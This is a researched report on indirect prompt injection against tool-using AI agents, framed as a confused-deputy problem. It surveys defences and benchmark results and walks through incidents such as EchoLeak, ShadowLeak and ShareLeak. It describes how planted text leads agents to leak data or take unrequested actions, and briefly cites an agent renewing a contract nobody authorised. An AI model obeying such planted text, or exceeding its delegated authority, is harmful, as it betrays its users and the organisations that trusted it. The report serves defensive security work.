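# AI agents as relays between untrusted parties and privileged systems

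## How can an agent carry an outsider's request into a closed system?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses calls to tools, receives the results and continues until the task is done. Companies connect agents to tools such as mailboxes, customer databases and payment services. The same agents read a lot of text written by strangers, including incoming email, web pages, support tickets and shared documents. Current models do not reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in that text. A stranger with no account on a company's systems can therefore sometimes cause an action inside them by writing something the company's agent will read.

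Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named this attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). The weakness behind it is older than language models. Norm Hardy described a program on a shared computer that used its own permissions to do damage for a user who lacked those permissions in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Many of the designs that now protect agents descend from the security research of that period.

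### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs a surrounding program to turn some of that text into actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The program sends the model the conversation so far, with a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes. The model then produces either a plain-language reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for software outside the model to do something, such as read a file or send an email. The model cannot execute the call itself, so the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

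Each message in the conversation has a role. System messages hold the developer's standing instructions, user messages hold the task, assistant messages hold the model's output, and tool messages hold the results of tool calls. But before every query, the program joins all the messages into one string and sends that string to the model.

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. An attacker with no access to the company's systems has sent the user an email that mentions the project.

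1. The surrounding program sends the user's request to the model, along with the developer's instructions and descriptions of the mail tools.
2. The model requests a search of the mailbox for messages about the project.
3. The program runs the search with the user's access rights and appends the matching messages to the conversation. The attacker's email is among them, and part of its text has the form of an instruction to send some other private message to an outside address.
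4. The program sends the longer conversation to the model. It now contains the user's request and the attacker's.
5. If the model follows the attacker's, it requests the send tool with the outside address as an argument. The program executes the call, and the mail server delivers a message that really does come from the user's account.
6. The loop continues. The model may well go on to write the summary and send it to the manager, in which case the user sees a finished task.

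The outsider's text enters at step 3, as a tool result. Every step uses the user's permissions, and the attacker never logs in to anything. Reading a hostile email does no harm by itself. The harm occurs at step 5, because it requires a consequential action, meaning a tool call that changes something or sends information out. A defence can therefore control what reaches the model or which tool calls the program then executes.

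The mail server has very little information for detecting that an outsider prompted a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar case through a company that runs several agents. A user authorises one agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and text in one of the messages requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but the restriction to reading is lost in the handoff. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the call. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that "a runtime credential is not task authority."

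### Hardy's compiler

Hardy called his account "a nearly true story". It took place about eleven years before he published it, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file in SYSX. Ordinary users could not write there, so the company gave the compiler a permission called the "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

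The company's billing file was in that directory too. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because of the compiler's licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy then asks who is to blame, which is hard to settle because the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler the licence. A check for the name of the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and a check for the directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the person who invoked it and the licence.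 The compiler had no way to keep them apart or to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that each name an object and grant the right to use it.

Three terms come out of this story. A *confused deputy* is a program with authority of its own that somebody leads into using it for a person who lacks that authority. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns this into four conditions. Let $U$ be a user, $D$ a deputy, and $(o, r)$ a privilege, that is, a right $r$ over an object $o$. A confused deputy occurs when

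- $(o, r) \notin Priv(U)$: the user does not hold the privilege;
- $(o, r) \in Priv(D)$: the deputy does;
- $U$ sends a request to $D$;
- as a consequence of the request, $D$ executes $(o, r)$.

At Tymshare, $o$ was the billing file and $r$ was the right to write to it. The definition requires only that the deputy is allowed to do something the user is not, and that the user's request causes the deputy to do it. It does not mention bad code or malice.

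*Ambient authority* is permission that applies to everything a program does, whoever prompted the action. Hardy does not use the phrase, but lecture notes such as UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* apply it to this case. The compiler's licence covered a file name typed by a user as well as the statistics file chosen by the programmers. The operating system let the compiler write to the billing file because the compiler had permission to do so.

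A *trust boundary* is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted part of a system. At Tymshare, one such boundary was the point where the compiler accepted a file name from the user. The compiler received the name without any record of who had supplied it, so that information no longer existed when the operating system made its check.

### What is different about an agent

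The agent in the email example has almost the same problem as the compiler. It holds the user's rights over the mailbox for the whole task, and those rights apply to every tool call, whatever text led to it. The mail server makes the same check that Tymshare's operating system made, with the same result.

Surapani and colleagues list three differences between an agent and the compiler. An agent chooses its actions probabilistically, and its choices depend on the text given to the model. Authority is spread across people, the organisation that runs the agent, the software, other agents and outside services. The hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas the compiler received it as an explicit argument.

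The last difference probably matters most. Outside influence reached Hardy's compiler through an input meant for a file name. A patient programmer could find that input and every place where the compiler opened a file, though Hardy doubted that the search would make it clear what to do. An agent has no such dedicated input, because the model interprets language and any text it reads may act as a request. This also makes the formal definition somewhat harder to apply, since its third condition has the user send a request to the deputy. The attacker in the example sent an email to a person. Whether that email counts as a request to the agent depends on what the model does with it, and nobody can determine this in advance by inspecting the program's inputs.

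In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". David C concluded that designers should work on limiting the damage. This argument applies to the model but not to the program around it, which is ordinary software like Tymshare's. Rules written into that program hold no matter what text the model has read, and David C accordingly recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

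### The author and the user

An outsider can reach an agent from two positions, and the same check does not work for both.

One kind of outsider writes something the agent will read, which is called indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues describe how an attacker can publish a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, send an email that an assistant will process, or trick people into pasting text into a chat themselves. The attacker may never see the agent and needs no account with the company that runs it.

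The outsider can also be the person talking to the agent. If this person puts manipulative text in the conversation, the attack is called direct injection, but often no manipulation is necessary. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy" for this situation. In its example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent for everybody's salary. The agent has access to the database for administrative work, and if it runs the query, the employee can see the salaries.

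The security company Quarkslab built a small demonstration of a medical assistant whose only tool fetched a patient's history by number. A logged-in patient asked for the history under another patient's number and got it. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system message limiting the model to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when the patient gave the assistant a file containing a hidden instruction, it returned the other patient's record again. The attack stopped working when Quarkslab changed the tool to check the requested number against the login session. Quarkslab designed the application to be vulnerable and used a small model from 2024, so the demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed today. It does show that the fault was in the tool, which returned any patient's record to any caller regardless of the model's instructions.

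The repair works in the patient's case because the software knew who was logged in and what that person was allowed to see. In the project-email example, checking the user's permissions would reveal no problem, because the user is allowed to read the mailbox and send messages from it. The person who lacks permission is the author of one email, and he is not part of the login session. Matching an agent's permissions to its user's therefore stops the employee and the patient, but not the author of the email.

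### Stealing data and causing actions

An attack through an agent can damage a company by leaking sensitive data or by abusing powers that the user has delegated to the agent, a distinction that Costa and colleagues draw. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates both with an imaginary email assistant, which an attacker might get to forward the private contents of the inbox or send fraudulent messages to the user's friends. Security specialists call the leak a failure of confidentiality and the unwanted action a failure of integrity.

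For theft there is a simple test. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it is exposed to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- it can communicate outward in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, designed the test for people who combine tools from different suppliers. Researchers have demonstrated many attacks against commercial products, but people can apply the test to a list of tools without knowing about any particular attack. Of the three conditions, they are most likely to overlook the outward channel. An agent can send data out by email, but also by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click, because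 the address can contain the stolen data. The agent in the project-email example meets all three conditions with only a mailbox, and removing any one of them would prevent the theft.

Even if the company blocks all mail from the agent to outside addresses and closes every other way out for data, the attacker's email could still lead the agent to delete the project's messages or send the manager a false summary. In the second case, the agent makes the exact call the user asked for, to the right person, but with the attacker's content. Willison's third condition describes how an attacker collects data, which an attacker who only wants to destroy or falsify it doesn't need to do.

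*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) offers a way to define what makes such an action unauthorised. It compares the agent with a reference agent that carries out a plan fixed before anyone reads untrusted content, and asks whether the real agent does anything the reference agent would not. In one of its cases, an injected command starts a calculator program. This violates integrity because the reference agent never runs the command, but secrecy is intact because the command reveals nothing, so a test that looked only for leaks would miss it. In another case, the plan contains a single payment, but the manipulated agent pays twice, first the attacker and then the bill.

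In November 2025, Willison conceded in his series *Prompt injection* that the three conditions cover only the theft of data. He welcomed Meta's version, which widens the last condition to "change state or communicate externally" and advises that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of the three properties in a session. He soon noticed that Meta's diagram marked the combination of reading untrusted input and changing state as safe, although an agent that does both may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the remaining property covers any sensitive system, private or not, so an agent without it can change nothing that matters. Meta also relabelled the pairs "lower risk". The reply is reasonable, but it depends on how developers interpret "sensitive". A developer who takes it to mean "confidential" will overlook harms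 such as deleted messages.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

A claim that a defence works means little unless we know which attacker it is meant to stop. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) observe that people who disagree about a defence often have different attackers in mind, and they describe the now-standard threat model.

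The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel. Nearly every channel is untrusted, including web pages, retrieved documents, files, email, tool results, the output of other agents, and memory the agent has kept from earlier sessions. The attacker also knows how the system works, including its defences, and can keep adjusting the attack against them. The attacker has no access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the software that enforces the rules on tool calls. The system message is trusted, and what the user types is trusted with some reservations.

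Costa and colleagues use much the same threat model but also specify what the attacker can see. The attacker cannot observe the text passing between the program and the model, but may observe the effects of some tool calls. Even a web search can leave a trace in the visitor statistics of a site the attacker owns. They treat tool descriptions as trusted, which excludes a supplier who writes a malicious one.

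The most consequential assumption in the standard threat model is that the user can be trusted. A defence can be sound under that model and still do nothing to stop a prying patient or an employee looking for salary data, because the model excludes malicious users. The assumption also fails when an honest user pastes in text that a stranger prepared, because the agent then gives the stranger's words the user's authority.

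The model also doesn't cover mistakes that nobody provoked. Costa and colleagues note that a language model may misread its user or make an unnecessary tool call even when all the data is trustworthy, with similar results. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a contract that nobody asked it to sign.

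## Why do models follow instructions found in data?

An agent's program sends the model a single string, which the model reads as a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). Special tokens mark where each message begins and what role it has. Training teaches the model to give weight to these marks, but nothing in the calculation forces it to. Every token can influence what the model writes next, so a sentence in a stranger's email can affect which tool call the model makes in the same way as a sentence from the user.

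Users often want a model to act on instructions it finds in data. A user who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the steps in the manual, and a user who asks it to work through a queue of support tickets expects it to do at least some of what the tickets request. An agent that ignored every instruction outside the user's message would be safe from indirect injection, but it couldn't do much of this work.

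### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Many early websites built these commands by pasting in a visitor's text, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could change what the command did. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the command with a blank in place of the visitor's text, and the database parses the command and settles its structure. The program then sends the text, which the database treats as a value whatever it contains.

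The fix for SQL injection depends on SQL's formal grammar, which lets a parser determine exactly which characters belong to the command. Natural language has no grammar of that kind. The same words, such as "Send the figures to Anna", can be an instruction typed by the user or part of an email that the user wants summarised.

Narisetty and colleagues describe SQL injection as one of several faults that arise when commands and data share a channel. Telephone networks once carried control tones on the voice line, where callers could forge them, and the industry later moved the signals to a separate channel. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that where engineers have fixed such faults, they did so by changing the system's structure rather than by detecting attacks.

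A database cannot execute a value bound to a placeholder in a query. Reliably labelling every token by its source would not give a model the same guarantee. The model learns from examples how to respond to the labels, so it can still follow an instruction in text labelled as data.

### Measuring the separation

In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Zverev and colleagues tested how well models distinguish instructions from data. They gave a model a task and a text to work on, and added a short instruction whose answer would be easy to recognise in the output. They put this extra instruction among the instructions in one run and inside the text in another. Of the cases where the model followed the extra instruction in the first run, their score is the share where it did not do so in the second. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the study found no usable separation in the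 models of the time. Neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) reliably produced it.

Attack success rates have fallen a long way since then, but attack tests usually involve stolen data, deleted files or payments, while the extra instructions in the separation test were harmless. A model may have become much better at refusing suspicious requests without becoming much better at recognising who a request comes from. If so, the improvement will be smallest for requests that look like ordinary office work.

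### Marking, training and classifiers

Some defences mark untrusted text. The program around the model puts delimiters at each end of a tool result, or changes the text throughout, for instance by inserting a special character between words. The developer instructs the model to treat marked text as data. For this to work, the program must identify which text is untrusted, which is easy for a web page and harder for a document that several people have edited. The model must also follow the instruction, which is a less reliable assumption because the mark and the instruction are just more tokens in the same sequence.

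Developers can also train the model to resist injected instructions. With an instruction hierarchy, a model learns to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over anything in a tool result. StruQ and SecAlign, two academic methods, train a model on texts with injected instructions and reinforce answers that address only the real request. All of these approaches depend on future attacks resembling the training examples closely enough for the training to generalize.

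According to Narisetty and colleagues, Jia and colleagues tested that assumption and found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model trained with an instruction hierarchy, gave in to already known attacks at rates of 68% on one test set and 75% on another. SecAlign's rates were originally near zero, but reached 46% and 88% against attacks adapted to it. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but they show how much a defence's first published result can differ from its result against an attacker who has studied it.

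A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that inspects text for signs of an attack. It relies on hostile text looking different from ordinary text. But an email requesting a payment may be genuine or an attack, depending on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the wording may not reveal either. A strict classifier will therefore block genuine messages, and loosening it will let attacks through. Jia and colleagues found that one detector, Attention Tracker, distinguished attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard tests but missed 69% of the attacks in another set. If the classifier is built on a language model, the text it inspects can mislead it too.

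Classifiers can still reduce the risk considerably. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, which included a new detection classifier. In some products, Anthropic has since added a second classifier that inspects the tool calls the model requests, alongside "probes" that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both independently. That would make the combination much stronger than either part, but the two may not fail independently, because an instruction that looks routine in an email may well lead to a tool call that also looks routine.

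### AgentDojo and the trouble with fixed attacks

Researchers who compare defences usually run them on AgentDojo, a test that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack chat system, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting also has several attacker goals, such as sending money to the wrong account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 attack cases. In each case, the attacker's text sits in a tool result that the agent will probably read during its task. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account.

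The two main measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Both are needed because an agent that never calls a tool would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it never opens the page with the hostile text or can't carry out the steps the attacker wants. For this reason, Anthropic counted only the attacks that each model encountered in its late-2025 browser tests.

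AgentDojo lets researchers add new attacks, but most published results use a fixed set. Those results can overstate how well a defence works, because its developers can see the attacks in advance and adjust the defence until those attacks fail. Real attackers can also adjust their attacks until they get past the defence. Nasr and colleagues, in *The attacker moves second* (2025), adapted attacks to twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

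Fixed sets of attacks also become less useful as tests over time. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from a competition in which thousands of people tried to break leading models. It kept the attacks that worked on several of them. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped reporting ART results because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The models had certainly improved, but a near-perfect score on old attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist new ones.

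### What happens when the attacker tries again

ART gave very different results in late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Rival models had rates as high as 92%. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the three Opus 4.5 figures to a coding test with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, but Anthropic's rates for that test, with the model reasoning at length before acting, are much lower at 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200. Anthropic also published two ART scores, one for indirect injection and a higher one that added attacks by the user, so The Decoder's three figures may include user attacks too.

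If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.047$, this gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate for ten attempts, 33.6%, is fairly close to the prediction, but the rate for a hundred, 63.0%, is far below it. The most likely explanation is that some cases are easy to attack and account for most of the early successes, while others resist no matter how often the attacker tries.

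Suppose that attacks never succeed in 37% of cases and that each attempt on the rest succeeds about 7.5% of the time. The overall rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the measured ones. Other mixtures would also fit, so this is only an illustration and doesn't prove that any case is immune. But it shows why 4.7% is a poor guide for a company with one particular agent. Depending on which group the agent belonged to, an attacker would either never succeed or have an even chance of succeeding by the ninth attempt.

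### Current models

Most published figures on prompt injection concern Claude, because Anthropic discloses more than its competitors. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by spring 2026. Anthropic gave results for four settings, some with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score, for known attacks on connected services. Google gave no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark.

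Anthropic replaced ART with a newer Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection, built with government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States and with other developers. It contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked across several models. In the July 2026 system card (safety and testing document) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. The fifteen-attempt rate was 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards. The benchmark is another fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic is reporting on its own product.

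The same document has results for attackers who refine their methods as they go. The table shows results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning. The first two settings used probes as safeguards, and the browser setting used probes plus the tool-call classifier.

| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt, model alone | Scenarios with a success, model alone | Scenarios with a success, safeguards on |
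|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 4 |
| Graphical computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 1 |
| Web browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |

The computer-use row shows the same clustering as the Opus 4.5 figures. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts means about fifteen successes, all in one scenario. If each attempt had succeeded independently at that rate, the attacker would have broken about nine of the fourteen scenarios. For the coding result, Gray Swan used an attacker it had optimised against earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

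With safeguards in place, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios, though the model alone failed in eleven. The Decoder then ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but at the 95% confidence level it is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

Results vary a lot between settings, even for one model. Opus 4.6, from earlier in 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. In a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the two-hundredth. More capable models aren't always more resistant. In the 2026 browser test without safeguards, Anthropic measured a success rate of 29.7% per attempt against its powerful Mythos 5 and 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5.

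Anthropic's models continued to improve in the autumn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for fast, repetitive work, followed in October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that it largely matched the company's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly in graphical computer use. A company that uses a cheap model to read large amounts of text should therefore check that model's own test results.

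An independent test from late 2026, *FrontierBreach*, produced less favourable results. The security company PromptArmor inserted attacks into long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and ran 22 models at medium reasoning effort. The attacks aimed at data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. They succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error for these rates are between two and just over four percentage points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. The attacks succeeded in 50.0% of cases against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 91.4% against Grok 4.5.

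Opus 5 also scored 10.0% on that test, five times its fifteen-attempt rate on Gray Swan's. The tasks, attacks and reasoning settings all differed, so the results don't contradict each other. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, so it has a reason to find ones that work, and Anthropic has a reason to publish low rates. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the rate for a company's own agent.

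### What a low rate is worth

Lower success rates still prevent a lot of harm. In the coding test, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. That twelvefold reduction helps against an attacker who plants one text and hopes that some agent will read it. Anthropic also points out that real attackers usually have a harder time than the ones in its tests, because they don't know the details of the system and repeated attempts may expose them. Narisetty and colleagues, who favour rules enforced outside the model, accept that defences inside it are useful as one layer among several.

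But a success rate is an average over the attacks and scenarios that testers chose, and an attacker can choose others. Agents' failures are also less independent than those of machine parts, because an attacker who finds a text that works can reuse it. Anthropic notes that a single hostile text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. If a thousand agents running the same model read that page, perhaps none will fail, or perhaps most will at about the same time, rather than the two or so that a 0.2% success rate would suggest.

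## What have published attacks through documents and web pages done?

Most published attacks through documents and web pages exploit flaws that security researchers found in live products, demonstrated in controlled tests and reported to the vendor. Some are laboratory demonstrations in settings the researchers built. Very few have known victims. A flaw in a live product shows that a stranger could have reached private data, but it doesn't show that anyone other than the researchers exploited it.

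### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's own data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, then passes whatever looks relevant to a language model. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may pass that email to the model.

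Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, turned this into a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attacker sends one email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model then follows the attacker's instructions to pick out sensitive material from everything it has been given and include that material in its answer. The attacker could obtain anything in the conversation at that point, including earlier messages and any file Copilot had fetched with the employee's access rights.

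The attack sends the stolen text out in the web address of an image. The employee's software requests the image automatically when it displays the answer, and the attacker can read the text in the server's record of that request. The employee sees at most a broken image and doesn't have to click on anything, which is why Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click".

The attack bypassed Microsoft's three safeguards: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that restricted where images could come from.

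EchoLeak did not need a tool call that sent a message, which was what caused the harm in the project-email example at the start of this report. Copilot searched the mailbox and wrote an answer as usual, and the data leaked when ordinary display software showed that answer. A check on consequential tool calls would have found nothing unusual unless it also treated the answer as a way for data to leak.

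Ravia compares the model to a "suid binary", a program on Unix computers that runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it. The sender of the outside email has no right to read internal files, so the attack uses the model's. The user who typed a file name used the permissions of Hardy's compiler in the same way.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fully repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and that customers had nothing to install. They also report that Microsoft began removing some kinds of links and images from incoming outside content, which closes one path for attacks. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts as well. This second measure changes the design, because an email that Copilot never reads can't steer it, but Copilot also can't answer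 questions about that email.

Aim Labs gave two different answers about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, as far as the group knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. According to the FAQ on Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email. If that option was available before the fix, the weakness was in the default settings, and few companies would have had a reason to change them.

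Microsoft and the United States' National Vulnerability Database also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In the copy of the entry kept by GCVE (2025), Microsoft rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the database's analysts rate it 7.5. Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and that the attacker could alter some data, while the analysts judged that neither was true. The disagreement about spread depends on whether an assistant that reads one person's files for a stranger has crossed a security boundary, and the scoring system predates such assistants.

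Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a production AI system. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two views are compatible because the older attacks usually required the victim to click a link or point the assistant at a hostile page, and EchoLeak required neither.

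### Two later leaks from mailboxes

ShadowLeak, which the security firm Radware disclosed in September 2025, was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web at length for a user. It worked when the user had connected a Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts how an email with hidden text led the agent to find sensitive messages and send them to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, where the agent runs, so neither the user's browser nor a company's monitoring of its own network could have recorded it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in every repeated test.

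In June 2026, a year after the EchoLeak disclosure, the security company Varonis published another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that chains three flaws and starts when the victim clicks a link. Text in the link becomes a prompt to Copilot's enterprise search, and two conventional web flaws then let the results reach the attacker. The attacker could take emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. A thief who obtains a code before it expires may be able to log in to an account directly.

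eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes that Copilot was working with the victim's existing permissions, so the attack could expose anything the victim was allowed to open. Microsoft patched the chain. SearchLeak got in by a different route from EchoLeak, and a defence that marks retrieved emails as untrusted would have missed it, since the hostile text arrived in the place where the user's own question belongs. What the two attacks had in common was Copilot's reach. After Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, Copilot could still search everything its user could open, and the next attacker only needed a new way in and a new way out.

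### Forms that anyone can fill in

Companies build their own agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, often to process requests that arrive through a form. Capsule Security found that text typed into a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal sites and shared files, could override the developer's instructions to the agent. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* says data then left through an email action connected to the agent. An attacker filling in the form could use whatever authority the developer had given the agent without having any of it themselves.

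Capsule reported the flaw, which it named ShareLeak, on 24 November 2025. Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026 and a week later published MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official entry for CVE-2026-21520. The one-sentence entry doesn't mention a form, an email or a language model. Capsule published the details in April.

Microsoft scored this flaw 7.5 and recorded no loss of integrity, although the attacker had made an agent send an email that nobody in the company had asked for. It had recorded a small loss of integrity for EchoLeak, in which the assistant sent no email. Scoring practice is still unsettled, which matters to anyone who uses these scores to decide which agents need attention.

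Reports also differ on how well the patch worked. SC Media's *After the identity fix* says that it closed one path for stealing data but did not fix the underlying confused-deputy problem. Claw Times, a less established source, reports that the patch did not fully prevent data from getting out. Adversa AI describes controls that detected the theft without blocking it, which may be the origin of Claw Times's claim. None of the three supports the idea that the patch made it generally safe to connect Copilot Studio agents to public forms.

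Capsule found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) covers both flaws. The entry point in Agentforce was a lead form, which companies put on public websites so that potential customers can leave their details. Companies can't restrict who fills in a lead form, because it has to accept text from strangers.

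Salesforce's response went further than Microsoft's. According to Claw Times, Salesforce fixed the specific scenario and also made human confirmation the default for actions that agents take by email. The confirmation applies even if hostile text gets in by a route nobody has found yet, but it depends on a person noticing that something is wrong with the email.

### Coding agents and the developer's permissions

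Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where teams store code and review changes to it. To propose a change, a developer opens a pull request, which contains the change and a description of it. A colleague reviews the pull request before accepting it, and many reviewers now ask a coding agent to help.

On 21 July 2026, Manifold Security, a company that studies agents, published an attack on this arrangement. *Invisible Ink* (2026) explains that a pull request's description can contain text that the web page does not display but an agent receives. When a reviewer asks the agent to look at the description, the agent reads the hidden text too, and it works with the reviewer's permissions. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Manifold's demonstration led the agent to read the internal wiki of a different project and post the contents back.

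The attacker in this case can already open a pull request in one project, and gains access to another through a colleague who belongs to both. Contractors and junior staff often have this kind of partial access. Blocking outside addresses would not have helped, because the agent delivers the data as an ordinary post inside the company's own Azure DevOps.

Microsoft already marked some untrusted text as data, but the attack used text it had left unmarked. Marking that text too would close this path, but the agent could still read every project the reviewer can.

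Coding agents are also attractive targets because they usually run on the developer's own computer and can execute commands there. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a laboratory demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems. A collection of code that looked clean led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, towards opening a "reverse shell", a connection that lets a remote person type commands on the machine. An attacker could then look for the developer's passwords and keys. 0DIN prepared the code and ran the agent itself, so the demonstration shows what can happen when a developer points an agent at unfamiliar code, but not how often it happens.

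Web pages can have the same effect. In June 2026, Microsoft described AutoJack, a chain of three flaws connected with AutoGen, its toolkit for building agents. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites* that a hostile page could make a browsing agent run code, and that Microsoft fixed the problem in time. Each flaw was minor alone, but they became serious because an agent that reads strangers' pages was running next to software that trusted it.

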